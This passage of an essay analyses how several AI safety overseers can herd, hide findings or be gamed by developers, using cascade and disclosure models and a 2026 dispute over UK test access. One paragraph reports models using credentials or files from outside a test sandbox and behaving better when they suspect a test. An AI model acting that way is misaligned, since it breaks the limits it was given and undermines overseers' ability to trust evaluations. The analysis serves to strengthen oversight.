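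Overseers can test in sequence without losing accuracy if each one sees the earlier test results as well as the verdicts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares judges who see only earlier verdicts with judges who also see the evidence behind them. When the evidence is shared, each test adds to what the next judge knows, and judges eventually settle on the right answer. A fifth overseer who saw the first four results could follow the majority of all five and would be wrong 16.3% of the time, the same as with sealed verdicts.

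Reporting probabilities would also prevent this cascade. If the first overseer said "70% safe" and the second said "50%", the third could work out that the second test had been worrying, which it couldn't do from a yes or no.

### Banerjee's version

Banerjee illustrates the problem with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. They all start out believing that restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine of them have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels the first person's, so the second person follows the initial belief and chooses A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, reasons in the same way, and everyone ends up at A.

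His main model has very many options, only one of which is right, and some people have no information. This is like asking overseers to name the worst flaw in an AI model. Suppose each overseer finds a candidate half the time, and a candidate is right 70% of the time. An overseer that finds nothing repeats the last flaw named. Now suppose the first overseer reports a flaw it has found, the second names the same flaw, and the third has found a different one.

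The third overseer can't tell whether the second confirmed the flaw or only repeated it, but two overseers would almost never find the same wrong candidate independently. If the first flaw is the right answer, the second overseer would name it either by finding it (0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35) or by finding nothing and repeating it (0.5), which gives 0.85. If the third overseer's candidate is right, the second would have named the first flaw only by finding nothing and repeating it (0.5). The odds therefore favour the first flaw by 0.85 to 0.5, or 1.7 to 1, so the third overseer names it too and nobody else hears about the flaw it found itself.

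For overseers this is easy to avoid. They can report everything they find instead of nominating a single worst flaw.

### Ties and starting odds

The 24.7% figure depends heavily on what an overseer does when the evidence is evenly balanced:

| What a tied overseer does | Unsafe models cleared in the end | Safe models rejected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its own test | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 24.7% | 24.7% |
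| Judges the model unsafe | 11.4% | 38.0% |
| Copies the previous overseer | 30.0% | 30.0% |

If overseers whose evidence is tied follow their own tests, the first two verdicts reveal both test results, and a wrong cascade needs two wrong tests in a row. The chance of eventually ending in one is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%, slightly lower than the error rate for five sealed verdicts. If they instead copy the previous verdict, the second overseer's test never affects its verdict, and the whole sequence depends on the first test.

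Cautious overseers might prefer to object when in doubt. This more than halves the rate of false clearances compared with tossing a coin, but a single objection at the start is then enough to reject a model permanently. Overseers therefore reject more safe models, and the average of the two error rates is still 24.7%.

The starting odds also affect whether a verdict reveals the test result behind it. If four in five AI models are safe, a worrying first test still leaves odds of 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, that the model is safe. An overseer that only wanted to be right would clear it whatever the test showed, so even the first verdict would carry no information. An overseer that required odds of 10 to 1 would object to every model, because even a reassuring test would raise the odds only to 9.3 to 1. Its verdict would also carry no information.

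### Why cascades are fragile

A long run of identical verdicts can be weak evidence, because verdicts add no new information once a cascade starts. After a hundred clearances, the odds that the model is safe are still about 3 to 1. If the next overseer has a test that is right 80% of the time, and the result is worrying, the odds fall to about 0.76 to 1, and it should object. The overseer after that will see that the odds are close to even and go back to relying on its own test.

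Publishing one more independent result can have the same effect. If someone releases a worrying result from another 70% test, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, and the next overseer's own test decides its verdict again. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why fashions and social conventions can change suddenly, since a cascade leaves people close to switching between two choices.

This fragility helps only if people know how little evidence is behind the run of verdicts. Many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants treated overlapping reports as independent. An official who did the same with the verdicts would count a hundred clearances as a hundred successful tests and dismiss the new result as an outlier.

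### When wrong cascades can't last

A test that is right 70% of the time can never change the odds by more than a factor of 7/3, so two earlier verdicts can outweigh it. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000) that if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be, a wrong consensus can't last forever and the group eventually settles on the right answer. This is because, however many judges have agreed, the next might have evidence strong enough to outweigh all their verdicts.

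Tests of AI models meet this condition only for evidence of danger. A working attack can be nearly conclusive evidence that a model is dangerous, but no test result is nearly conclusive evidence that it is safe. One such attack can therefore end a mistaken run of clearances, but no single test result can do the same for a mistaken run of objections.

A wrong run of clearances can also take a long time to end. Suppose that each overseer of an unsafe model has a 10% chance of finding conclusive proof of the danger. The run would still continue through another ten overseers 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and few models will ever have that many. Each extra clearance would at least be slight evidence of safety in this case, because the overseer would have objected if it had found proof. Each one would multiply the odds that the model is safe by 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

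### What people do in experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used one urn with two light balls and one dark ball, and another with two dark and one light. They picked an urn at random, and students in groups of six took turns to look privately at one ball drawn from it and guess aloud which urn it was. The students heard the earlier guesses but never saw the earlier balls. A student who relied only on their own ball would be right two times in three, and each correct guess earned $2.

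Cascades formed in a little over 70% of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. Some cascades were wrong because students followed early mistakes against the evidence of their own ball. So people can reason their way into a cascade even when they are rewarded only for being right.

By contrast, Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) combined data from 13 experiments of this kind and looked at the situations in which participants would have done best to follow the others and ignore their own signal. Participants earned only 53% of the possible payoff in those situations, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random. The average participant went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, when anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

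In the coin-toss example, the odds that the third overseer's worrying test result is wrong are only 1.3 to 1. Weizsäcker's average participant would have stuck with the result and objected.

That reluctance costs the individual but helps the group. Suppose overseers keep reporting their own results until one verdict is k ahead of the other, and only then start to follow. For every series of test results that puts the wrong verdict k ahead, there is a mirror image, with right and wrong results swapped, that puts the right verdict k ahead. The mirror image is (0.7/0.3)ᵏ times as likely, so:

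probability of a wrong cascade = 1 / [1 + (0.7/0.3)ᵏ]

This gives 30% if overseers follow a lead of one, 15.5% for a lead of two and 7.3% for a lead of three. With a lead of three, an overseer that sees two clearances and gets a worrying result has to object, even though the objection will be wrong 70% of the time. The objection helps the next overseer by revealing that result.

It is hard to say whether professional testers would lean towards their own results or towards other testers' judgments. These experiments used simple problems and small payments, and the participants knew exactly how reliable their signals were. But Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments in which professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes against their own signals, and a study of kidney patients who turned down good organs because earlier patients in the queue had refused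 them. An institute that has spent three weeks on its own tests may well trust them too much, while one that did a quick check may readily follow a better-known institute.

### Skipping the test

The basic theory assumes that everyone gets their own evidence without effort or expense. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that people are more likely to follow others when gathering evidence takes effort or money and they can choose not to do it.

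In the coin-toss example, the second overseer is right 70% of the time whether it runs its own test or copies the first overseer. An overseer that cared only about its own accuracy would therefore copy and save the money. The third would know that the second had added no information and would face the same choice, so the group would run only one test however many overseers it had.

For an institute with a small budget, this is probably a greater risk than suppressing its own findings. It could treat a model that a larger institute has already cleared as a low priority and spend its time on something else. That may be a good use of its money, but officials should know that it has not tested the model, so that they don't count its silence or endorsement as a second opinion.

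### Do overseers follow each other?

None of the published evaluations described so far shows an overseer adopting another's conclusion that contradicted its own results. Singapore's institute revised its mathematics score in the network's first exercise, but only to correct an error after the institutes had found the technical cause.

A lack of documented cascades, in which overseers follow earlier verdicts over their own judgment, would be weak evidence that they never happen. Overseers usually publish only their final conclusions, and from outside a cascade looks the same as honest agreement. To tell the two apart, someone would need to know what each overseer thought before it heard from the others. If overseers sealed their first verdicts and opened them later, readers could see which overseers had changed their minds and whether they cited new evidence as the reason.

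The theory also fits poorly when overseers publish percentages, which give far more information than a yes or no. It fits best when others learn a decision without seeing any of the tests, as they might with the National Security Agency's classified reviews or an auditor's one-line opinion.

### What a later tester can do

An overseer benefits from seeing earlier evidence. Suppose there are ten possible dangers to check and each of two overseers has time for five. If both choose at random, together they will check 7.5 of the ten on average. If the second knows which five the first has checked, it can check the other five. The second needs only a list of the dangers the first checked, which the first can send without revealing any results.

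Testing in sequence can also save effort. Suppose an official wants the majority verdict of five overseers whose tests are right 70% of the time. Once three verdicts match, any remaining tests can't change the outcome. An official who commissions the tests one at a time and stops there needs an average of 3.9 tests, with the same 16.3% error rate as running all five. This works only if the official hides the earlier verdicts from later overseers. It is also slow, because five two-week tests could take ten weeks.

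Checking a repair has to come last. SecureBio rechecked the updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. A new tester might have been more likely to notice a repair that worked only on SecureBio's own requests, but it would have needed to know about the original problem.

Overseers can get most of these benefits without risking a cascade by sealing their first results and sharing the evidence afterwards. Each would run its main tests, then record its results and a provisional verdict. Once all had done so, they would open the records, look for gaps and spend the remaining time on follow-up tests. They wouldn't have to start or finish on the same day.

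An overseer could seal its verdict by giving it to someone outside the group. It could also send the others a digital fingerprint of its written verdict, which would later prove that the overseer hadn't changed the text. The text would need to include random characters, since otherwise the others could compute the fingerprints of "safe" and "unsafe" and see which one matched.

Sealing results shouldn't delay a warning. An overseer that found something dangerous would still tell the developer at once, and the developer would have to keep this from the other testers until they had recorded their results. That is harder if the developer fixes the flaw during testing, because the others would then have to either switch to the new version or finish testing one the public will never use. For a serious flaw, it would be sensible to switch and note which version each result came from.

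### Britain's place in the queue

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 showed that governments may also want to decide the order. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The British institute didn't get to test it before the launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. But a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

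Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. According to the Indian Express, the British institute confirmed in a letter that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Business Standard reported that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, though the British government played down the effect.

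Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Either the American review of GPT-6 Astra finished before the British institute tested it, or the policy had exceptions.

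Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico report, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The British institute could presumably have used the public versions, but it stood to lose early access and the variants with safeguards switched off.

It isn't clear whether the White House was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says it was. But Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report from early September, says only that some British officials suspected an American request and had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment.

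The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, naming only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

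Access seems to have continued since then. The British institute, METR and another tester, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports a statement from OpenAI that the institute also tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It remains unclear whether the institute ever tested Mythos 5.1.

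The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra give an idea of what a missing tester might have found. UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in, and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The model broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, according to TRT Haber. The institute had expected the test to stay useful for months. An American review could have reached a similar conclusion about the model's abilities, but only by running a different test.

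The missing test of Mythos 5.1 also left a gap in the institute's record. Anthropic measured how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. The rate fell from 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than earlier Claude models did, so some of the improvement may be limited to tests. The institute had published its own findings on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. If it had tested all three versions in the same way, it would have been better able to judge whether the improvement was real.

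### What an American-first rule does to the evidence

Whether or not such a rule makes American systems more secure, its effect on the overseers' combined judgment depends on what the second tester learns from the first.

Even if the American reviewers send only the model, the British reviewers may infer from its arrival that it was cleared, which would make their tests less independent than sealed ones. Suppose the first reviewer has the error rates of the invented overseer from the first section and sends on only the models it clears. Of every 100 models, 77 reach the second overseer, and 72 of those are safe, which gives odds of 14.4 to 1. If the second overseer is equally accurate and finds a danger, its result divides the odds by 7.5, leaving 1.9 to 1 that the model is safe. The second overseer would then have reason to doubt its own finding, even if it knew nothing about the first reviewer's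 tests.

That reasoning would be a mistake if the American review had a different purpose. Its stated aim was to secure American systems before other countries got the models. A model could pass such a review because agencies had finished patching their software, even if it was still dangerous to everyone else. British testers would need to know what the first review covered before giving any weight to its outcome.

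The British institute would learn much more if the American centre also shared its findings. It could then concentrate on what the first review had missed and check any repairs. Such sharing looks less likely than it did a year earlier. In August Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its assessments of models, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

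Going second also leaves a reviewer less time. If a first reviewer had taken ten of SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra and the release date had stayed the same, SecureBio would have had eight. Finishing after the release is not much better, because models are soon replaced. Mythos 5.2 replaced Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks.

If Britain doesn't get to test a model at all, the group loses one judgment. In the earlier example where any of three overseers could stop a release, that would raise the share of unsafe models released from 0.8% to 4%.

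A government that insists on going first for security reasons could still avoid most of this damage. The American reviewers could tell the British institute which subjects they had covered but withhold their findings until the institute had recorded its own. The two could then compare evidence before the release, if the developer had left enough time for both reviews.

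## How reputation and fear of blame change what overseers report

In an information cascade, overseers ignore their own tests because they think the earlier verdicts are better evidence. An overseer engaged in reputational herding still trusts its own test but publicly agrees with the others to look competent or avoid taking the blame alone. Showing an overseer the evidence behind another verdict can correct a mistaken belief, but it won't help if the overseer already disagrees and is keeping quiet.

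### Why agreement can look like ability

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who decide in turn whether to invest and who care how able they seem. Able managers get useful signals and the rest get noise, but no manager knows which kind they are. The key assumption is that able managers tend to see the same thing, or what *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) calls "a piece of the same truth". Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one manager isn't able.

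Here is an invented example with overseers. Half of them are able, and able overseers all get the same result on any given AI model, which is right 80% of the time. The others' results are coin tosses. Safe and unsafe models are equally common. Overseer A reports first and B second, and everyone later learns whether the model was safe. If both report honestly, an observer who started out thinking B 50% likely to be able would end up with one of these figures:

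| | A was right | A was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B was right | 65% | 53% |
| B was wrong | 13% | 46% |

If overseers A and B are both wrong, both may still be competent, since the same evidence could have misled them. If only B is wrong, B can be competent only if A is not and guessed correctly, which is unlikely.

Now suppose A clears a model and B's test is worrying. The two results cancel out, so B thinks the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If B objects, its reputation ends up at 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. If B clears the model and the observer takes this as honest, its reputation ends up at 65% or 46%, an average of about 56%, so B does better by agreeing. An observer who realises that B would clear the model whatever its test showed learns nothing from the verdict and leaves B's reputation at 50%, which is still better for B than 33%.

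An official who takes both clearances at face value will put the odds that the model is safe at about 2.8 to 1, although the two test results imply even odds.

In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding can occur even if able people's errors are independent. It can happen simply because one answer already looks more likely. For example, if four in five models are safe and an overseer's test is right 70% of the time, an overseer that wants to look competent will clear a model despite a worrying result. An overseer that only wanted to be right would do the same.

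Overseers who have private reasons to think they are able risk less by dissenting. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, B could contradict A without damaging its reputation if it had reason to think it was at least 67% likely to be able, because dissenting would also signal that confidence. If able overseers' errors were independent, 55% would be enough. A well-established institute might have reason to be that confident, but a new one that has never learned whether its verdicts were right probably wouldn't.

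### When disagreement looks like ability

*Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) finds the opposite bias in a model of judges who know their own ability. Able judges rely more on their own reading of the law, so they contradict earlier decisions more often. Weaker judges who want to seem able then contradict them too often, which economists call anti-herding.

Appeals discourage judges from contradicting earlier decisions, because doing so makes an appeal more likely and a higher court can expose a mistake. Levy finds that judges decide better when the people who promote them learn the right answer only through appeals. If those people could always learn it, contradicting earlier decisions would carry no extra risk of exposure.

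An alarm about an AI model can work in a similar way. The developer has good reason to recheck an alarm, which discourages overseers from raising one just to get noticed, since they risk embarrassment if the alarm proves false. The developer has little reason to recheck a clearance, so a careless one may go unexposed.

The desire to look competent can also discourage cooperation. Levy (2004) finds in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* that some decision-makers refuse free advice, and that advisers slant their recommendations because they expect the decision-maker to contradict them. An institute that wants credit for its own discoveries might prefer not to read another institute's report.

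Concern for reputation can push overseers to agree with others or to differ from them. Small or new overseers are probably more tempted to agree with a famous institute, and confident ones to announce something everyone else missed.

### Who should speak first

One traditional remedy is to let the least senior members speak first. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where junior judges spoke first in capital cases. If the strongest expert speaks first, weaker ones may not dare to disagree. But if weaker experts speak first and agree with each other, they can also silence a stronger one.

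Their example has four experts who are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time. Suppose these experts are overseers, and the three least accurate get worrying results while the most accurate gets a reassuring one. Together, the four results favour danger by 5 to 3.

If the overseers report from weakest to strongest, the first two objections make the odds 3 to 1 that the model is unsafe. The third overseer's test can change these odds only by a factor of about 2.8, so it would object whatever its test showed, and the others learn nothing from its objection. The strongest overseer's test changes the odds by a factor of 5, so it reports honestly and clears the model. The official wrongly concludes that the model is probably safe, at odds of 5 to 3. Swapping the last two overseers fixes this, because after the strongest has cleared the model, the third can report honestly, and its objection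 makes the odds favor "unsafe" again.

With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order brings out all the useful information. In the basic model, having everyone report at once does, if both answers are equally likely at the start. If one answer is already more likely, hearing a strong expert first can be better.

### Avoiding blame

Political scientists have studied the fear of blame mainly in governments. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood later described three ways officials protect themselves. They can offer excuses, hand risky decisions to someone else, or choose policies that are hard to criticise, such as following a set procedure, doing what everyone else does or declining to act.

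To avoid blame, an AI overseer could run only the standard tests, agree with a better-known institute or publish measurements without a verdict, but each can also be the right choice. The American and British institutes had good scientific reasons for not saying whether o1 was safe, so the lack of a verdict doesn't show that an overseer is avoiding blame.

An overseer can get into trouble for clearing an unsafe model or for raising a false alarm. A false clearance could ruin its reputation, but only if the model causes harm and people trace the harm back to the model. A false alarm immediately annoys the developer, and perhaps ministers who want the company to invest in their country. If the developer grants access voluntarily, it may not let the overseer test the next model.

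Suppose an unsafe model has a 1 in 20 chance of causing harm that people trace to it, and that taking the blame would be 100 times as bad for an overseer as the row over an objection. An overseer judging alone would then object if it thought the model more than 20% likely to be unsafe, since 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1. Now suppose that another overseer has already given a verdict, and that two overseers who agree split the blame or the row equally:

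| Other overseer's verdict | Probability of danger needed for an objection |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Safe | 40% |
| Unsafe | 10% |

An overseer that puts the danger at 30%, after allowing for everything it knows, would object if it were alone but stay quiet if the other overseer had cleared the model. An official who needs odds of 10 to 1 that the model is safe would want an objection whenever the danger is above about 9%. If blame were 1,000 times as bad as a row, the three thresholds would fall to 2%, 4% and 1%, and overseers would object too often. A single disaster involving a model they had cleared could therefore make lenient overseers overcautious.

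*Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) finds that concern for reputation can make experts more cautious. In the paper's model, an expert recommends either a risky action that can visibly fail or a safe one whose outcome reveals little. If failure is especially damaging to experts with good reputations, they recommend the risky action less often but are right more often when they do. For an overseer, the risky recommendation is to clear an AI model. However, the theory assumes that everyone sees whether risky advice worked. An unsafe AI model that nobody has yet misused looks like a success, so overseers have less reason to fear exposure.

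For now, most overseers probably have more to fear from raising an unwelcome alarm than from wrongly clearing a model, because they would face anger over the alarm immediately and may never be blamed for the false clearance. The public reports on AI models don't show an overseer softening a finding for this reason, but they probably wouldn't show it if it happened.

### Evidence from drug panels and forecasters

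Some of the most relevant evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees of outside experts vote on whether to recommend new drugs. Members used to vote one after another, but in 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting because it worried that early votes were influencing later ones.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate how often members copied each other. An earlier version, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), describes a dataset of more than 10,000 votes. They estimated that about half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way, and that about 9% of the votes cast in sequence were herd votes. The second figure is much lower, presumably because earlier votes often agree with a member's own view or are too evenly split to outweigh it.

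The statistical model in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* assumes that panel members want their votes to be correct, so it treats copying as learning from others. Some members may have copied to avoid standing out, but the estimates can't show how many, so they aren't direct evidence of reputational herding.

Another study points the other way. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined meetings of a panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to end up in the minority, whether votes were sequential or simultaneous. But the study included only meetings with a split vote, so it left out any in which everyone had followed the first speakers.

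Professional forecasters can also exaggerate their differences. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* used an Israeli survey of companies' inflation forecasts that controlled what participants learned about the consensus, and found a significant tendency to move away from it.

All of this evidence comes from other fields. Drug panels cast formal votes, and forecasters soon find out what inflation was, but AI overseers usually don't vote or soon learn whether they were right. Still, the studies show that experts can move too close to others' views or too far from them, so an official shouldn't assume that AI overseers only copy each other.

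### Strategic voting

Overseers might also vote against their own evidence for a reason unrelated to reputation. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that jurors can rationally do this even when they all want the right verdict. A juror's vote matters only if it changes the outcome, and the juror can infer what evidence the others must have seen for that to happen.

Suppose a model needs clearance from all five overseers. Each runs a test that is right 70% of the time, safe and unsafe models are equally common, and all five overseers want to release a model only if the odds that it is safe are better than 10 to 1. One of them gets a worrying result. If anyone else objects, the model won't be released, so this overseer's vote matters only if the other four clear it. If those four vote according to their own test results, they all got reassuring ones. With four reassuring results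 and one worrying one, the odds that the model is safe are (7/3)³, or about 12.7, to 1, so the overseer should clear the model despite its own test.

But the other four can reason in the same way, and if they all ignored their tests, their clearances would mean nothing. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out that when a jury must be unanimous to convict, jurors ignore evidence of innocence just often enough that none could do better by voting differently. As a result, requiring unanimity can lead to more false convictions than majority rule, even though it is supposed to protect innocent people.

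With eleven overseers instead of five, the same method implies that an overseer with a worrying result would clear the model about 44% of the time. The group would release about 0.4% of unsafe models and 13% of safe ones. If the overseers voted honestly, the group would release almost no unsafe models but only 2% of safe ones, which is why they would not vote that way. Adding more overseers wouldn't help, because even a very large panel would release about 0.4% of unsafe models and only 9% of safe ones. Majority rule would bring both kinds of error close to zero.

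This reasoning doesn't fit today's overseers well. Most publish reports instead of casting votes, and no fixed rule turns those reports into a decision. A report can be useful even when other overseers have objected, because the developer can fix each flaw. The theory also assumes that overseers know how accurate the others are and agree on how much risk is acceptable, which they often don't. It would be more relevant if a law required several bodies to approve or reject each model. Even then, overseers with the same aims could avoid the problem by sharing their test results before voting.

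### Remedies and their drawbacks

Sealing first verdicts prevents overseers from copying each other, but an overseer can still guess what the others will conclude, especially about a model that everyone expects to be safe. An overseer might also write its sealed verdict defensively if it feared that a court or legislature could later demand the record. A trusted outsider could keep the verdicts and publish only statistics, but officials would then not see the reasons behind each objection.

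Publishing dissent would give officials those reasons. A report could include objections from staff within an institute as well as disagreements between institutes. But Ottaviani and Sørensen warn that more outside visibility might increase conformity, because dissenters have more to lose when more people are watching. They also note that ranking experts against each other can encourage them to contradict the consensus in the hope of overtaking their rivals. Leaving out names would help with both problems, but there are so few overseers that readers could often guess who had objected.

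Officials could also score overseers' predictions against later events. A common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will break a model's safeguards within 60 days. If it says 20%, its expected score is:

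0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

If it says 5% to please the developer, its expected score is worse:

0.2 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1825

Under a proper scoring rule, an overseer gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. But officials can score only predictions that later events will show to be right or wrong, and "this model is safe" isn't one of them. Repairing a model after a correct warning can also make the warning look wrong, so the prediction has to name the version of the model. Giving a prize only to the best scorer would encourage overseers to gamble on extreme predictions.

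Lukyanov and colleagues suggest paying experts a bonus when their risky advice succeeds, which makes them more willing to give it. Paying AI overseers this way would be dangerous, because they would earn bonuses for clearing unsafe models that nobody happened to misuse.

### Records that would reveal herding

Sealed first verdicts would show which overseers had changed their minds, but not always why. To work out why, someone would also need to know when each overseer heard about the others' verdicts and what contact it had with developers and ministers. A change that follows new test results is probably honest persuasion, but one that follows a minister's phone call, with no new evidence, is much more suspicious.

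An experiment could separate persuasion from concern for reputation more clearly. Evaluators would judge practice models whose dangers the organisers already knew. Each would record a private verdict, see another overseer's verdict and then give a final one. The organisers would tell a randomly chosen half of the evaluators that officials would see their final verdicts with their names attached, and promise the other half anonymity.

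Honest persuasion should affect named and anonymous evaluators equally. If named evaluators switched 30% of the time when their verdict conflicted with another, and anonymous evaluators switched 15% of the time, concern for reputation would account for about half of the named group's switches. The organisers would need about 120 such conflicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, and the anonymous evaluators would have to believe that their names would be kept secret.

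## How developers influence the group through access and disclosure

The earlier theoretical models mostly take each overseer's evidence as given. In practice, a developer often decides which overseers get access to an AI model, which version they see and which of their results the public can read. The developer can therefore change what the group appears to conclude without changing any overseer's mind.

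### Why silence can give bad news away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't lie about them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so hiding bad results doesn't work and the salesman might as well disclose everything.

Suppose an overseer gives each AI model a safety grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the developer decides whether to publish it. If every developer kept quiet, officials would assume the average grade, 3. Developers with a 4 or 5 would therefore publish. The silent developers would then have grades of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. The average among the remaining silent developers would fall to 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, officials would learn that any developer still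 silent had a 1.

In the general proof, a developer can always publish the exact grade, so it never chooses a report that leaves officials with a lower opinion of the model than the grade would. Officials are therefore never too pessimistic. If they understand the developer's motives, they are also right on average, which would be impossible if they were sometimes too optimistic and never too pessimistic. Their opinions must therefore always match the truth.

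### When nobody knows whether a result exists

This argument works only if officials know that there is a grade to hide. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling fails when the audience doesn't know whether the sender has any information.

Suppose overseers grade only half of all models, and outsiders can't tell which half. A developer with a 1 or 2 can now withhold the grade and pass for one whose model wasn't tested. Of every 100 models, 50 have no grade and would average 3, while 20 have a hidden 1 or 2 and average 1.5. Models without a published grade would therefore average (50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) / 70, or about 2.6. Developers with a 3 or better still publish their grade, but those with a 1 or 2 do better by withholding it.

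If officials knew that nine models in ten had a grade, they would infer an average of about 1.7 from silence, so only developers with a grade of 1 would choose to stay silent. An overseer can therefore make concealment harder by announcing that it has tested a model, even if it must keep the findings secret.

Officials may also lack the time to read everything. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A reader who knows that a summary contains the best three of ten results can infer that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but without knowing the total, the reader can't tell whether any results were left out.

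### One clearance from three overseers

Suppose a developer can approach three independent overseers, each of which clears 20% of unsafe models. The developer needs to publish only one clearance and can hide any objections. An unsafe model fails to get a clearance only if all three overseers reject it, which has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512. It therefore gets at least one clearance 48.8% of the time.

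If the three overseers always made the same mistakes, asking all of them would help the developer no more than asking one, and an unsafe model would be cleared only 20% of the time. Independence usually makes a group more accurate, but here it gives the developer more chances to get a mistaken clearance. With ten independent overseers, an unsafe model would get at least one clearance 89% of the time.

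The developer's hiding of objections in effect imposes the most permissive voting rule, under which a release is stopped only if all three overseers object. If the developer has to publish all three results, the official can choose a stricter rule, and independence becomes useful again. Majority rule would cut the share of unsafe models released from 48.8% to 10.4%, and stopping at any objection would cut it to 0.8%, but with more false alarms.

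A sceptical official can allow for hidden objections, but they still make a clearance weaker evidence of safety. Suppose four models in five are safe and the official requires odds of safety better than 10 to 1. A clearance from an overseer that the developer had to name in advance raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 18 to 1. If the clearance may instead be the most favourable of three verdicts, 99.9% of safe models and 48.8% of unsafe ones would get one. It then raises the odds only to about 8.2 to 1 (4 × 0.999 / 0.488), so the official would have to hold back every model, including the safe ones.

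Two recent papers study this kind of scepticism. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the audience can't see how many experiments the sender ran, so it may suspect that some results are missing. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the audience also takes into account that the sender chooses what to disclose.

A list of the overseers that the developer approached, in order, would remove most of the uncertainty. If the developer stops at the first clearance, everyone can work out that the earlier overseers objected. Each objection divides the odds of safety by eight:

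| Overseer that cleared the model | Odds that it is safe |
|---|---|
| First one approached | 18 to 1 |
| Second one approached | 2.25 to 1 |
| Third one approached | 0.28 to 1 |

The list would also have to name the version each overseer tested. A developer that fixes a model after an objection has a good reason to seek another opinion, and the old objection may no longer apply.

### Choosing a lenient overseer

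Overseers also differ in how strict they are. Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006) studies companies that choose who certifies their product. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval is more persuasive.

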